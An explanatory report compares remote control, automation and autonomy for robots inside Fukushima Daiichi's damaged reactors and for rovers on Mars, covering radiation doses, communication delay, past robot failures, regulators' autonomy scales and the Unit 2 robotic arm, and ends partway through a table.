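# Autonomous AI and robots at damaged nuclear sites and on Mars

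## Damaged reactors and Mars as places to work

Engineers use robots where people cannot go. At Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station on Japan's north-eastern coast, three wrecked reactors are too radioactive inside for anyone to enter. No one has ever been to Mars. In both places, a robot has to find its way and do useful work while the people responsible for it see only part of its surroundings, and on Mars they see them after a delay. Some of these robots only follow a person's commands. Others choose some of their own actions, an ability engineers call autonomy. How much autonomy a robot needs, and how much harm a bad choice can do, depend largely on where it works.

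After a magnitude 9.0 earthquake on 11 March 2011, a tsunami knocked out power to the cooling pumps at Fukushima, and the fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. The molten fuel mixed with the structures around it and solidified. Japan's economy ministry, METI, calls this material fuel debris in *Important Stories on Decommissioning* (2026). The three units contain an estimated 880 tonnes of it, according to World Nuclear News in *Fuel debris removal from Fukushima reactors delayed*.

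Very little of the melted fuel debris has been removed. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company Holdings (TEPCO), retrieved 0.693 grams in November 2024 and 0.187 grams in April 2025, together about a billionth of the total. Three months after the second retrieval, TEPCO postponed the start of full-scale removal from the early 2030s to 2037 or later, because Unit 3 alone needs 12 to 15 years of preparation. The official target for finishing the entire clean-up is still 2051. Yamaguchi reported in *Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant faces new delay in removing melted fuel debris* (2025) that TEPCO's head of decommissioning concedes this will be hard to meet, and that some experts expect the work to take more than a century. The 12-to-15-year estimate also depends on assumptions. In January, TEPCO (2026) described work to validate the preparation plan, with an outlook due within one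 to two years.

### Inside a damaged containment vessel

A Fukushima-type reactor is a set of nested containers. The fuel sat in the reactor pressure vessel, which is made of thick steel and stands on a hollow concrete cylinder called the pedestal. The primary containment vessel, a steel shell with a concrete wall outside it, surrounds both. Pipes, cables and rails pass through that wall in sleeves called penetrations. Robots enter through these penetrations, most of which are small, blocked or under water.

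Unit 3 has the narrowest entrance. X-53, the only penetration TEPCO could use, is about 140 millimetres across. In March 2026 operators pushed a small launch pad through it and flew drones from the pad. Each drone weighed 95 grams, measured 130 by 120 by 40 millimetres, and carried lights and a battery that lasted about 13 minutes. The drones made 21 flights over 11 days without a crash. TEPCO's *Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area) using Micro-drones* (2026) reports fog that cut visibility to about 3 metres, standing water, a bent platform and, under the pressure vessel, fallen tubes and tilted housings from the control-rod machinery. The drones could not fly on the south-east side, across from the transmitter, because the radio link there was too poor.

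One of the drones climbed to about 9.4 metres above the pedestal floor. The bottom of the pressure vessel is at about 9 metres, so TEPCO thinks the drone briefly flew inside the vessel through a gap about 3 metres wide that should not be there. TEPCO has since lowered the water, exposing floors that were submerged in March, and plans another round of flights to inspect them.

The other two units are damaged in different ways. At Unit 1, underwater robots found deposits 80 to 100 centimetres thick around the pedestal openings. In March 2023 one of the robots went inside the pedestal. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF) reported that the concrete there had melted away along nearly half the circumference, exposing the reinforcing bars. Camera images are not enough to identify the lumps on the floor, and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) noted that investigators had not established whether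 those around the access port were fuel debris or part of the original structure. At Unit 2, workers got an instrument into the pressure vessel itself in April 2026, but it was only a flexible fibrescope about 6 millimetres thick, which they fed by hand through an old water-gauge pipe that narrows to 6.4 millimetres.

### Grays, sieverts and the dose rates at Fukushima

Two units describe a dose of radiation. The gray (Gy) measures absorbed dose, D, and equals one joule of radiation energy deposited in each kilogram of any material, including flesh, glass and silicon. The sievert (Sv) applies only to living bodies. To calculate a dose in sieverts, specialists multiply the absorbed dose in an organ by a factor for the type of radiation, H = w × D, where w is 1 for gamma rays and 20 for alpha particles. For a whole-body figure, they add up the organ doses, giving more weight to sensitive organs.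 The sievert indicates long-term risk, chiefly of cancer, so doctors use grays for doses large enough to kill quickly.

When gamma rays reach the whole body evenly, the dose is about the same number in grays as in sieverts, so records from Fukushima mix the two units. TEPCO first published its 2017 readings from Unit 2 in sieverts per hour and later changed them to grays per hour, because equipment rather than a person was absorbing the dose.

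The older figures in the table below come from JAEA's *Understanding dose inside PCV and RPV*, which lists readings by place and date. The figures for the inside of Unit 2's pressure vessel come from TEPCO's *Results of RPV internal investigation* (2026). The Unit 3 figures come from TEPCO's second report on the micro-drone investigation, published in August 2026 under the same title as the first.

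| Place | Date | Dose rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, above the first-floor grating | March 2017 | 3.6–12 Sv/h | JAEA |
| Unit 2, air space of the containment | March 2012 | 31.1–72.9 Sv/h | JAEA |
| Unit 2, on the control-rod rail | February 2017 | about 70–80 Gy/h | JAEA |
| Unit 2, near the inner pedestal wall | February 2019 | about 6.4–7.6 Gy/h | JAEA |
| Unit 2, inside the pressure vessel | April 2026 | about 0.6–4.7 Gy/h | TEPCO |
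| Unit 3, outside the pedestal | March 2026 | about 0.5–6.0 Gy/h (estimate) | TEPCO |
| Unit 3, inside the pedestal | March 2026 | about 1.5–7.5 Gy/h (estimate) | TEPCO |

A whole-body dose of about 4 Gy received in a short time kills roughly half of people who go untreated. A person would absorb that dose in under four minutes on Unit 2's rail and in about half an hour at the worst spot in Unit 3.

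The drones at Unit 3 tolerate 200 Gy, about fifty times the dose that would probably kill a person. At 7.5 Gy per hour, a drone would reach its limit after nearly 27 hours, and a ten-minute flight adds little more than 1 Gy. The fibrescope at Unit 2 can take about 1.2 million Gy. Machines can tolerate so much more than people because radiation damages them differently. It kills people mainly by destroying cells that have to keep dividing, such as those that make blood. A camera fails when charge builds up in its chips or its lens darkens, and the dose it can take depends on its parts. A robot may therefore be able to work where a person would die, and a dose in sieverts can't be used to predict how long it will last.

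The dose rates are less certain than they look in a table. Gamma rays make white specks in a video image, and TEPCO often estimates the dose rate by counting the specks. Early in 2017 this method gave 530 and 650 Gy per hour at two points in Unit 2. That July, TEPCO cut the figures to about 70 and 80 in *Internal Exploration of the Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel (PCV)* (2017). Staff had lowered the brightness threshold for counting a speck during an equipment check and had not reset it. They had also calibrated the camera with cobalt-60, although most of the gamma rays in the vessel come from caesium-137, which produces more specks for the same dose. Separately, one of four dosimeters was reading high. The Unit 3 estimates use the same principle, with a dosimeter reading of about 0.6 Gy per hour near the entrance as a reference. Tests put their accuracy at about ±20 per cent below 10 Gy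 per hour, though other radioactive substances in the vessel could affect this.

### The surface of Mars

Radiation is a small matter on Mars by comparison. A detector on NASA's Curiosity rover has measured about 0.2 thousandths of a gray a day, so an hour on Unit 2's rail delivers as much as some nine hundred years on the Martian surface. (In sieverts the Martian figure is about three times higher, because cosmic rays include heavy particles that do more biological damage than gamma rays.)

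The main difficulty on Mars is its distance from Earth, which averages 225 million kilometres. The signal delay makes it impossible to drive a rover there by joystick, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). JPL, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, runs Perseverance, a six-wheeled rover the size of a car that landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021. The ground there includes bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples. Rocks can damage a wheel or catch the underside of the rover, and loose sand can trap it. Pictures from orbit give planners a good idea of the slopes and large boulders, which is more than anyone had for the inside of Unit 3, but they miss many of the hazards to the rover's wheels.

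The air on Mars is cold and thin, with less than a hundredth of the pressure on Earth. At Jezero it is around −20 °C on a mild afternoon and −80 °C or lower at night, and this daily swing strains joints and solder. Heaters keep the sensitive parts warm but use power. Dust gets into mechanisms and settles on solar panels. In 2018, a planet-wide dust storm ended the Opportunity rover's mission by blocking the sunlight it ran on. Perseverance doesn't need sunlight because it draws its power from the heat of decaying plutonium, but nobody can change a worn wheel or clean a lens by hand.

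### Delay, link and rescue

A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars as the planets move, and about 12.5 minutes at the average distance. At that distance, if an operator saw a rover start to slip and immediately told it to stop, the command would arrive about 25 minutes after the slip began. At Fukushima, the operators are close enough that the delay is only a fraction of a second, mostly from video processing, so distance doesn't require robots there to operate autonomously.

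Damaged reactors and Mars also differ in how reliably operators can communicate with their robots. In a reactor, steel, concrete and probably water (TEPCO suspects that it absorbs the signal) can cut off a drone a few metres from its transmitter, with little warning. A cable avoids this but can snag on wreckage. The link to Mars is low-bandwidth and intermittent, but mostly predictable. Orbiters relay the rover's data when they pass overhead, a few times a day, and controllers stop sending commands for about two weeks every two years, when the Sun is between Earth and Mars. A rover that loses contact can usually stand still until the link returns, but a drone flying over water with ten minutes of battery can't wait.

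Workers at Fukushima can service robots outside the containment, but the chances of rescue fall quickly once a machine is inside. A sealed glovebox outside Unit 3 held six drones, which workers could swap and recharge without opening the containment. In July, TEPCO (2026) found that the 22-metre arm (AFP, 2026) it was preparing for Unit 2 needed a new joint motor, while mechanics could still reach it. Jiji Press, in *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*, reported that the arm entered the containment on 2 October. When a crawling robot jammed on Unit 2's rail in February 2017, TEPCO cut its cable and left it there. A lost robot can also become an obstacle. The hole that provides the only way into Unit 3, X-53, normally holds the water-level and temperature gauges, and a device stuck there would keep the gauges out and block further access.

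No one can reach a robot on Mars to rescue it. The Spirit rover broke through a crust into soft sand in 2009, and its controllers gave up after months of trying to drive it out.

### Who is harmed, and what a hazard is

Workers outside the wall are the first people at risk at a reactor. Most of the site is now safe enough for ordinary work clothes, but the team that fed the fibrescope into Unit 2 stood where the dose rate was about 4 millisieverts (mSv) per hour. At that rate, a worker would reach Japan's five-year limit of 100 mSv in 25 hours. In the five years to March 2026, nobody received more than 100 mSv and four people received between 75 and 100 mSv, according to the labour ministry (MHLW, 2026).

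The robot's own work can add to the danger. To insert the fibrescope, workers had to cut a pipe leading into the pressure vessel. They first froze a plug of ice in the pipe and lowered the pressure in the containment to keep gas from leaking out, and they chose a cutter that makes no sparks. The instrument was likely to pick up radioactive material inside, so the plan called for a decision at each stage of the withdrawal on whether to bring it back. A failed robot at Fukushima may therefore be dangerous as well as difficult to recover.

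The public and the environment are also at risk, not only the workers. The containment is their main protection from the debris, and every new opening could leak. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) says that the arm at Unit 2 enters through a structure that isolates the inside of the vessel from the outside, with a connecting pipe that shields radiation. A robot that tore such a seal, or stirred up dust behind a leaking one, could harm the public. Too much caution with the robots also does harm, because it prolongs the risk that the debris already poses to people nearby, which the clean-up is meant to lower.

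A rover that fails on Mars hurts nobody at present, but its owners lose the mission and whatever it would have found. The Perseverance mission cost about $2.7 billion.

A rover can contaminate Mars with microbes from Earth even if it never breaks down. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, and to avoid harming Earth's environment with material from them. Space agencies call this planetary protection, and most follow standards maintained by the Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body. Technicians clean a Mars lander and count the bacterial spores on it before launch. They have to clean it far more strictly if it is to enter a "special region", a place warm and wet enough for microbes from Earth to multiply. Even a well-cleaned rover carries some microbes, and if they took hold in such a region, later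 scientists might be unable to tell them from Martian life. Nobody would know how to undo this contamination. A rover could cause it by driving into a special region, or by crashing on buried ice, which a plutonium heat source might melt.

If crews follow robots to Mars, more kinds of harm will be possible there, and they will be more like those at a damaged reactor. Crews would depend on machines for air, power and shelter, and a robot that damaged any of these machines could kill them.

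In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm, such as loose radioactive dust, a heavy arm moving near a seal, or a sandy slope in front of a rover. A safety function is an action that prevents or reduces a particular harm, such as cutting the arm's power before a collision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is adequately safe for a given use in a given place. The evidence must apply to that place. For example, a test in which a drone survives 200 Gy is good evidence that it can operate for ten minutes in Unit 3, but no evidence that it can survive a night at −80 °C.

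## What autonomy means and when it is needed

Operators flew the drones in Unit 3 while watching their video. Nobody can drive Perseverance that way, so its drivers send it a plan and find out later how the drive went. Engineers have names for both arrangements and several in between, but they don't all use the names the same way.

In remote control, or teleoperation, a person commands the robot's movements from a distance while watching what it does. An automated machine carries out steps that people fixed in advance. For example, a nuclear power station's protection system shuts the reactor down whenever a measurement such as pressure passes a set limit. An autonomous machine chooses its own actions towards a goal, within stated limits, without a person approving each one. A rover that finds its own way round a boulder is acting autonomously.

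Autonomy is supervised when a person watches the machine and can intervene before it does harm. It is full when nobody can intervene in time, either because nobody is watching or because an order to stop would arrive too late. People still choose a fully autonomous machine's goal and limits beforehand and study the results afterwards. A rover can therefore be fully autonomous during a two-hour drive, even though people direct the mission closely from day to day.

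Other definitions vary in breadth. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that covers any system that makes and executes a decision towards a goal "without full, direct human control". That could include a drone that keeps itself level while a pilot steers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives a much narrower definition in a footnote to its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, where a system counts as autonomous if training on data determines both when it acts and what it does.

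Perseverance probably does not meet the NRC's test for autonomy, even though it chooses its own path. The NRC's footnote bases autonomy on how engineers built the software rather than on what they allow it to do. According to *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026), the rover's navigation system maps the ground from pairs of camera images and picks a path by geometry. The paper proposes adding a learned terrain model to such a system, not replacing it.

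### Ability and authority

Ability is how hard a task the software can do, such as recognising a rock or planning a route, and authority is what it may do without a person's permission. A system can have much of one and little of the other, though the two are easy to confuse because clever software seems more independent.

In December 2025, engineers at JPL had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, plan the route for two of Perseverance's drives. Claude studied pictures from orbit, chose the waypoints and wrote the commands. This took considerable ability, but Claude had no authority over the rover, which could not act on the plan until people sent it. The engineers reviewed the plan and made small changes, partly because they had ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

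A robot in a reactor building might act on its own only when its radio link drops, reversing along the path it came by until the link returns. This is automation, because the robot doesn't choose among courses of action, and the program can be simple. The program has far less ability than Claude but more authority, since it can move a heavy machine while nobody can see or stop it. If something has fallen across the path behind the robot, the robot may back into it.

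Authority can also be narrow or broad. PIXL, an X-ray instrument on Perseverance's arm that measures the chemistry of rocks, adapts its data collection to what it finds. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) describes this as apparently the first time a spacecraft on another planet has made decisions by analysing composition. Those decisions concern only how the instrument gathers data. In 2026, researchers working for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gave the comparable example of a face-recognition system that controls access to a site, which has complex software but can only let someone in or keep them out.

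One way to tell how much authority a machine has is to see what happens when the person in charge does nothing. A machine that waits for approval is only giving advice, but if it goes ahead unless someone objects, it has authority and the person has a veto. A veto is little use if the person has only seconds to use it or has stopped paying attention because the machine is usually right. The research for ONR describes how users come to rely too heavily on AI, for example because it did well on easy cases. If people approve whatever the software suggests, it has authority in practice even though the written procedure gives it none.

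### Three scales compared

Sheridan and Verplank's scale of autonomy, which Abeywickrama and colleagues mention, has ten levels. A machine at the tenth level needs no human supervision. Space agencies and nuclear regulators have since made shorter scales for their own purposes.

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization, ECSS (2025), defines four levels in its standard for operating uncrewed spacecraft, ECSS-E-ST-70-11C:

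- **E1:** People on the ground control normal operations in real time. The craft can store some commands for safety.
- **E2:** The craft carries out a schedule that people on the ground planned.
- **E3:** The craft adapts its operations, for example by starting a stored procedure when a particular event occurs.
- **E4:** People give the craft goals, and it re-plans the mission to meet them.

These levels apply only to normal operations. ECSS has separate requirements for faults, and even a craft that normally has little autonomy may have to operate without help from the ground for weeks after a serious failure. For deep-space missions, the recommended minimum for this period is ten days more than the longest interruption of contact by the Sun, or about 24 days for Mars. People on the ground must also be able to switch each autonomous function on and off.

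The NRC's 2023 scale for AI in commercial nuclear activities has five levels. Level 0 involves no AI or autonomy. At Level 1, software assists people in ways that would not affect the plant's safety or control. At Level 2, its recommendations could affect either, and a person vets each one and carries it out. At Level 3, the software decides and acts under human oversight, and at Level 4, it does so without relying on human oversight. The NRC calls the levels "notional" and expects that higher ones may require closer scrutiny. They are not rules, and in October 2024 the NRC concluded that its existing regulations were generally sufficient for AI. According to its *Super Intelligence* page, the agency has begun to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its publications, following an executive order of September 2026. The new term covers the same technologies and does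 not change how much authority they have.

In Britain, ONR and the Environment Agency tried out regulating AI in workshops with the nuclear industry. Their report, *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, distinguishes three grades of AI: AI that advises, AI that makes decisions for a person to check, and AI that makes decisions as part of an autonomous control system. It calls the second grade "supervisory", which is confusing because in supervised autonomy the person supervises. The grades are workshop findings, not formal policy.

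The table places four cases on these scales. The placements are approximate because ECSS wrote its levels for spacecraft and the NRC wrote its for power plants.

| Case | European level | US level | British grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators fly a drone while watching its video | E1 | 0 | None |
| A robot reverses along its path when the link drops | E3, or off the scale if losing the link counts as a fault | 0 | None |
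| An AI on Earth plans a drive, and people approve it | None for the AI; E2 for a rover that only follows the plan | 2 | Advises |
| A rover finds its way round rocks while out of contact | E3, arguably E4 | 4 | Controls |

The reversing robot shows a weakness in the two nuclear scales. Both are based on the use of AI, so a conventional program is ranked lowest or not at all, whatever it does unsupervised. The European levels apply to any software, but they measure only how well a spacecraft can operate without ground control, not how much harm it could do.

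The NRC's levels combine how much authority an AI has with the consequences of using it. Levels 1 and 2 both cover advice and differ mainly in whether the advice could affect safety. ONR and the Environment Agency separately consider the AI's authority, the application's safety significance, its complexity, and whether the AI keeps learning after installation. This makes it easier to see which factor is causing concern.

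The newer research for ONR proposes four levels: information, advice, limited control and full autonomy. For the NRC, "full" means that no person is involved, while in this research it also means that the AI plans complex sequences of actions affecting several systems. An AI that adjusts one valve with nobody watching would therefore be at Level 4 for the NRC, but could count as limited control in Britain. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), also written for ONR, by the safety consultancy Adelard, rates the relative risk as low for the first two levels, medium for limited control and high for full autonomy. It adds that an AI that only gives advice can still be very dangerous if it misleads people making critical decisions. It recommends working out how to assess systems up to limited control before attempting full autonomy.

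### The argument from delay

None of these scales indicates how much autonomy a robot needs. On Mars, the usual argument is that help would come too late. Before people can help, a signal has to reach them, they have to decide what to do, and their reply has to travel back. Either signal may also have to wait until the robot and the Earth are in contact. A robot must therefore handle an event itself if

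*T* < 2*d*/*c* + *W* + *H*

where *T* is the time from the first sign of trouble to the harm, *d* is the distance, *c* is the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometres per second), *W* is the total wait for contact and *H* is the time people take to decide.

In June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). That is a little over 93 metres an hour. Mars was 362 million kilometres away when the rover made the drives that Claude planned, so a signal took about 20 minutes each way. A rover moving at 93 metres an hour covers about 62 metres in the 40 minutes before a reply could arrive. When Mars is at its average distance of 225 million kilometres, the rover covers about 39 metres before a reply arrives.

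These figures assume that *W* and *H* are zero, but they never are. If Mars is at the greater distance, the next orbiter passes in three hours and the engineers need an hour to decide, the reply takes about 4 hours and 40 minutes. A rover that kept driving would cover about 430 metres in that time, more than its record for a whole day.

The rover could instead drive one metre, stop, send a picture and wait for instructions. On level ground nothing would happen to it while it waited, so *T* would be very long and the inequality would not hold. But at the average distance between Earth and Mars, it would cover only about ten metres in the time its record drive took, even if people on Earth replied instantly. The rover therefore needs autonomy both to stay safe and to make useful progress. It has to deal with some events itself, such as a wheel starting to sink, because they need a response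 within seconds or minutes. People could choose its path round each rock, but then it would hardly get anywhere.

A rover on the Moon may need autonomy almost entirely for speed. The proposed rover Endurance would drive 2,000 kilometres in four years at about 1 kilometre an hour. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to go to the Moon and back, and Endurance would move less than a metre in that time. Even so, *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025) rules out driving it from Earth, because relay satellites would be available only part of the time and the rover could not keep up the necessary speed. Here the waiting time *W* matters much more than the distance.

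Titan, Saturn's largest moon, is at least about 1.2 billion kilometres from Earth, so a reply takes over two hours. A half-hour flight there would end before the first picture reached Earth. People couldn't supervise the flight, but an unsupervised craft doesn't always have to make choices. The European probe Huygens parachuted to Titan's surface in 2005 by following a programmed sequence. Automation was enough because its engineers could work out the steps in advance. A craft that flew from place to place would have to choose a safe landing spot on ground nobody had seen up close, because it couldn't hover for two hours while people chose one. Anthropic imagines probes exploring oceans beneath the ice of Titan or Jupiter's moon Europa. Radio barely penetrates salt water, so such a probe might be out of contact the whole time it was underwater, and it would need authority over nearly everything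 it did.

### Reasons for autonomy at a damaged reactor

At Fukushima, a signal takes only about five millionths of a second to travel through a kilometre of cable, far less time than the operator takes to react. If the video is half a second late and the operator needs another second to react, a robot crawling at 5 centimetres a second moves 7.5 centimetres before it stops, and a drone flying at half a metre a second moves 75 centimetres. That may be too far in a cramped space, but a sensor that stops the robot automatically can prevent a collision without any ability to plan. Delay alone therefore justifies some automatic reflexes at Fukushima, but not a robot that chooses its own course.

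A broken link is a better reason for autonomy. While the link is down, *W* may have no limit, and a drone's battery may run out before the link returns. If the robot loses the link by accident, reversing along its path may be enough. It then has authority to move only over ground, or through air, that it has already crossed. If operators want to send it somewhere the signal doesn't reach, such as the south-east side of Unit 3, it needs autonomy to find its way among obstacles that no one has seen, unless engineers can get a cable or a relay into the area.

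Poor camera views are a weaker reason for autonomy than they seem. Fog and radiation specks hide things from the operator, but also from a robot that steers by the same camera. The robot's software may do even worse than a person if engineers trained it on clear pictures. The researchers working for ONR point out that it can be very hard to check automatically whether an image falls within the conditions the software was designed for. Autonomy would help if the robot had information that the operator couldn't easily use, such as the force on each joint of an arm. Even then, it may be better to pass that information to the operator. One trial case in the workshops concerned a robot in a glovebox, a sealed box for handling radioactive material. In one version, a person moves the robot's arms from a distance, and an AI helps by making the controls push back to prevent a collision but doesn't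 plan the work. In the other, the robot does the job itself while a person supervises remotely.

Operator workload is a stronger reason for autonomy where the work is repetitive. Participants in the ONR/Environment Agency workshops listed round-the-clock operation and more consistent performance than a human's among the benefits for the glovebox. Fukushima has had little repetitive work with debris so far, but full-scale removal would involve much more. If it started in 2037 and continued until the official deadline of 2051, crews would have to remove an average of about 170 kilograms a day. Operators probably could not guide every movement at that rate. However, Canadian, British and American regulators quoted in the research for ONR warn that people stop monitoring a system that usually works, and then cannot act as an effective backup.

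Autonomy could also let one operator look after several robots. If each robot needs attention for *a* minutes and then works alone for *n* minutes, one person can manage at most (*a* + *n*)/*a* robots. With two minutes of attention and eight minutes alone, the limit is five. The real number would be lower, because two robots may need help at once and each must be able to wait safely for its turn. Running several robots at once is of little use inside Unit 3, where everything has to go through one narrow hole. It makes more sense for surveying large buildings, and ONR mentions autonomous surveying as a way to clean up old nuclear sites with less harm to workers. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a wheeled robot that regularly photographs a room containing radioactive material, which is a suitable job. They assume that the robot has a detailed map of the inspection points and that radiation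 levels stay stable, which nobody could assume inside a wrecked reactor.

Reducing workers' radiation dose is the reason for autonomy that most needs a fair comparison. Technicians now do the glovebox work by hand, so a robot would reduce their exposure, but a remotely controlled robot would provide most of that benefit too. ONR and the Environment Agency recommend comparing the benefits of AI with those of more traditional techniques, which in this case means remote control.

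At Fukushima, the operators already work at a distance, but the crews who install the equipment are exposed to radiation. If five people each spend an hour at 4 millisieverts per hour, their combined dose is 20 millisieverts, whether or not the robot then steers itself. Autonomy could increase that dose if it needed extra sensors that the crew had to install and repair. To reduce the dose, engineers would have to automate some of the crew's own jobs, such as changing the robot's tools and batteries.

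## Remote control at Fukushima and unattended robots on other nuclear sites

Operators have steered the robots inside Fukushima's reactors remotely since 2011, and an autonomous robot would have to do better than these robots have. TEPCO has abandoned several machines and delayed others. The causes matter more than the number, because autonomy could prevent only some kinds of failure.

### Failures since 2011

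Quince, a tracked robot that Japanese university researchers had built for rescue work, surveyed the reactor buildings in the first months after the accident. On 20 October 2011 it climbed through the Unit 2 building to measure radiation. On the way back, its communication cable failed on the third floor, where TEPCO left it. The designers gave two later versions a radio link as well as a cable, so that if one robot's cable failed, operators could still reach it by radio through the other robot.

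In April 2015, TEPCO sent two crawlers into the containment vessel of Unit 1. Each could straighten out to pass through a pipe and then fold into a U shape to drive over the floor grating. The first had inspected 14 of its 18 points when it jammed in a gap in the grating, after travelling about 10 metres. The second went round the other way until radiation ruined its camera's picture, and TEPCO abandoned that one too.

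A week before the crawler jammed on Unit 2's rail in February 2017, operators sent in a cleaning robot to wash deposits off the rail with a water jet. After about two hours its camera picture began to darken, and the operators pulled the robot out while they could still see. This left the rail only partly clean, and deposits jammed one of the crawler's tracks a few metres short of the pedestal.

For the first debris sample, in 2024, TEPCO used a telescopic device that worked like a fishing rod, with a small grab hanging from its tip. Workers pushed it into Unit 2 from behind with a series of pipes. On 22 August, just before the device was due to go in, they found that the pipes were in the wrong order. Workers in heavy protective clothing had prepared the pipes in a high-radiation area, with no TEPCO staff there to check. Work resumed on 10 September but stopped a week later, when the two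 cameras at the tip no longer sent pictures. After replacing the cameras, TEPCO reopened the valve into the containment at 9:08 a.m. on 28 October. TEPCO's *Recommencement of the Unit 2 fuel debris trial retrieval* (2024) shows its staff watching from the remote operations room as the crew joined the first two push pipes.

| Date | Equipment | What went wrong | Main cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
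| October 2011 | Quince, Unit 2 building | Cable failed | Link | Abandoned |
| April 2015 | First crawler, Unit 1 | Jammed in the grating | Environment | Abandoned |
| April 2015 | Second crawler, Unit 1 | Camera failed | Machine | Abandoned |
| February 2017 | Cleaning robot, Unit 2 | Camera darkened | Machine | Withdrawn early |
| February 2017 | Crawler, Unit 2 | Deposits jammed a track | Environment | Abandoned |
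| August 2024 | Telescopic device, Unit 2 | Pipes in the wrong order | People | 19-day delay |
| September 2024 | Telescopic device, Unit 2 | Cameras failed | Machine | Six-week delay |

The causes overlap, since radiation in the environment damaged the cameras. Still, the loss of Quince seems to be the only failure that autonomy might have prevented. If Quince had been able to find its own way downstairs, it might have come back without its cable. Autonomy would not have freed a jammed track or repaired a camera. Software that judged the ground better than a person might have kept the first crawler out of the gap, but it would have had the same poor view. The problem with the pipes was an assembly mistake made outside the vessel.

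The list is weak evidence about autonomy in general because it has only seven cases and people controlled all of the machines. It can't show what mistakes an autonomous robot would have made. It also leaves out the successes. In 2019 a remotely operated device touched the deposits under Unit 2's pressure vessel and lifted some of them, and the drones in Unit 3 never crashed.

### The 22-metre arm in Unit 2

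The arm that TEPCO put into Unit 2 in October 2026 weighs 4.6 tonnes and has 18 axes, or separately driven movements. Japan's International Research Institute for Nuclear Decommissioning (IRID) developed it with technology from the British company Veolia Nuclear Solutions, whose jointed arms help maintain fusion reactors. According to IRID's *The Project for Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation* (2026), manufacture began in Britain in autumn 2018 and the arm reached Japan in July 2021. It then spent almost five years in testing, maintenance and modification.

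TEPCO postponed the arm's first use four times, according to Yomiuri Shimbun's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026). After the 2024 camera failure, engineers tested the arm's own cameras and found that some could not withstand as much radiation as the manufacturer had specified. Spares were unavailable, so they switched to another model for the most exposed positions. METI (2025) gave this change as the reason for moving the start to the 2026 financial year. Water in a connector caused a communications error during testing, and TEPCO sealed the connector (TEPCO, 2026).

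The fault that appeared in July was in the brake at the arm's third joint. Each joint motor has a brake, which a permanent magnet holds shut when the power is off so that the arm keeps its position. Switching on the power should release the brake, but this one stayed shut. TEPCO found nothing wrong with the electrical system and concluded that the problem was mechanical. The company had replaced the joint's motor and gearing during earlier maintenance, and they had passed their tests.

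The arm sits in a 30-tonne metal enclosure that is sealed to the containment and becomes part of its boundary. It extends through an opening called penetration X-6, with only about 10 to 20 millimetres to spare. It first clears its path by cutting up rails, a hoisting fixture and electrical conduits with a jet of water and grit. It then scans the space with a laser to build a three-dimensional model. After that, it is due to collect debris with a metal brush or a small vacuum container, film the surroundings, and measure gamma rays and neutrons. TEPCO prioritises the clearing and scanning because it needs the measurements to design larger retrieval equipment.

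TEPCO hopes to collect several grams of debris this time. The two earlier samples from the reactor weighed less than a gram in total. The second measured about 5 by 4 millimetres, according to Radwaste Solutions' *TEPCO releases initial analysis of Fukushima-2 fuel debris sample* (2025). In a full-scale rehearsal, the operators collected 0.436 grams of imitation debris with the brush.

### How people steer it

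Workers had to adjust the telescopic device's position by hand at the site, whereas the arm mostly follows programs that its operators prepared in rehearsal. They moved it through a full-size mock-up one step at a time and saved each successful movement in what TEPCO (2024) calls a teach-and-repeat file, which sets the motion of every axis. When the arm is in the reactor, an operator in a remote control room runs the file with a mouse while watching the joint angles, the speed, the camera pictures and a virtual model of the surroundings. Extending the arm fully takes about an hour.

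This is automation, because the arm repeats a path that people chose and tested. If the reactor differs from the mock-up, the operators edit the file. IRID's *原子炉格納容器内部詳細調査技術の開発* (2025) describes training them to do this, with separate roles for a team leader, an arm operator, a camera operator and an operator for a second machine, the manipulator.

The manipulator is a pair of smaller robotic arms inside the enclosure that changes tools and cameras and puts debris samples into containers. Each arm can carry about 20 kilograms. An operator in the control room moves a matching pair of arms, and the manipulator copies the movement. According to Fukushima Prefecture, the control arms also respond to what the manipulator touches. The crew therefore uses automation for long, repeatable movements through narrow gaps and remote control for work that varies each time.

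A repeated movement is safe only if the arm reaches the positions specified in the file. With the original control system, the fully extended arm ended up 60 to 75 millimetres from where it should have been, and the worst error along the way exceeded 90 millimetres. IRID replaced the control system, which cut the error at full extension to 4 millimetres or less and the worst error along the way to 15 millimetres. Inside the penetration, the arm's position differed from the virtual model by at most 6 millimetres, which fits within the gap, though IRID made only three test runs with the new system. The change also removed a software fault that sometimes stopped one axis while three were moving. Because the new system is Japanese-made, engineers can now see how all of it works, which was not true of the old one.

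The virtual model of the surroundings is less accurate. IRID had operators scan a mock-up under a water spray like the one inside the reactor, then guide the arm to the bottom using the model and the cameras. At seven points, IRID compared the clearance in the model with the actual clearance, which the operators did not know.

| Obstacle and stage | Real clearance | Clearance in the model |
|---|---|---|
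| Pedestal opening, passing through | 60 mm | 17 mm |
| Platform opening, passing through | 80 mm | 77 mm |
| Middle frame, passing through | 270 mm | 125 mm |
| Pedestal opening, arm at the bottom | 65 mm | 10 mm |
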